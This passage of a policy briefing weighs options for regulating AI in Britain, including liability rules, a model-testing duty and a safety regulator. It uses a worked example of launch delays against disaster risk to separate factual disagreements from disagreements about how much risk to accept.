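| Clearer liability | Good once victims have identified the model | Mostly through the courts, after a claim | Only by deterrence | Relies on victims and courts | No |

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks no single approach would be enough, and wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together. Some proposals would support each other. For example, a safety regulator could enforce the duty to prevent harm, and the evidence it gathered could help victims prove their claims.

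### Facts, and how much risk to accept

Reynolds's main objection to a testing duty depends on how developers would respond. If they would still sell in Britain and show AISI their models, most of his case fails. The EU's experience will provide some evidence about sales. Ministers could learn something about AISI's access by asking developers privately what they would do under different versions of a law, although developers would have a reason to exaggerate.

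The economic effect of regulation is also a question of fact. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee uses OECD estimates to suggest that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argues that the country won't get the full benefit unless people trust AI. Opponents of a law expect regulation to slow adoption. Regulation could plausibly both build trust and slow adoption, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

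Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a regulator's checks delay 20 launches a year by two weeks each, and each week of delay costs Britain £10 million in lost benefits, for a total of £400 million a year. Suppose the checks would also prevent a disaster that would cost £20 billion. If the disaster had a 3% chance of happening each year, the checks would save an average of £600 million a year, more than they cost, but at a 1% chance they would save only £200 million.

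Someone who puts the chance at 3% and someone who puts it at 1% disagree about a fact, though no one yet has the evidence to settle it. Two people who agree on 1% can still disagree about the checks. One might oppose them because they cost twice as much as they save on average, while the other might support them for the same reason people insure their homes, even though most will pay more in premiums than they ever claim.

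When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in October, Byrne said that AI companies must not have "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". How much control is enough, and how far Britain should tolerate models arriving late or not at all to get it, are questions about what risks to accept.

In February 2024 the government said it would legislate only if existing measures were falling short. Waiting for evidence of that is sensible for harms that start small, because regulators can see them and respond. It is much riskier for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the first clear evidence that existing measures had failed might be an attack.
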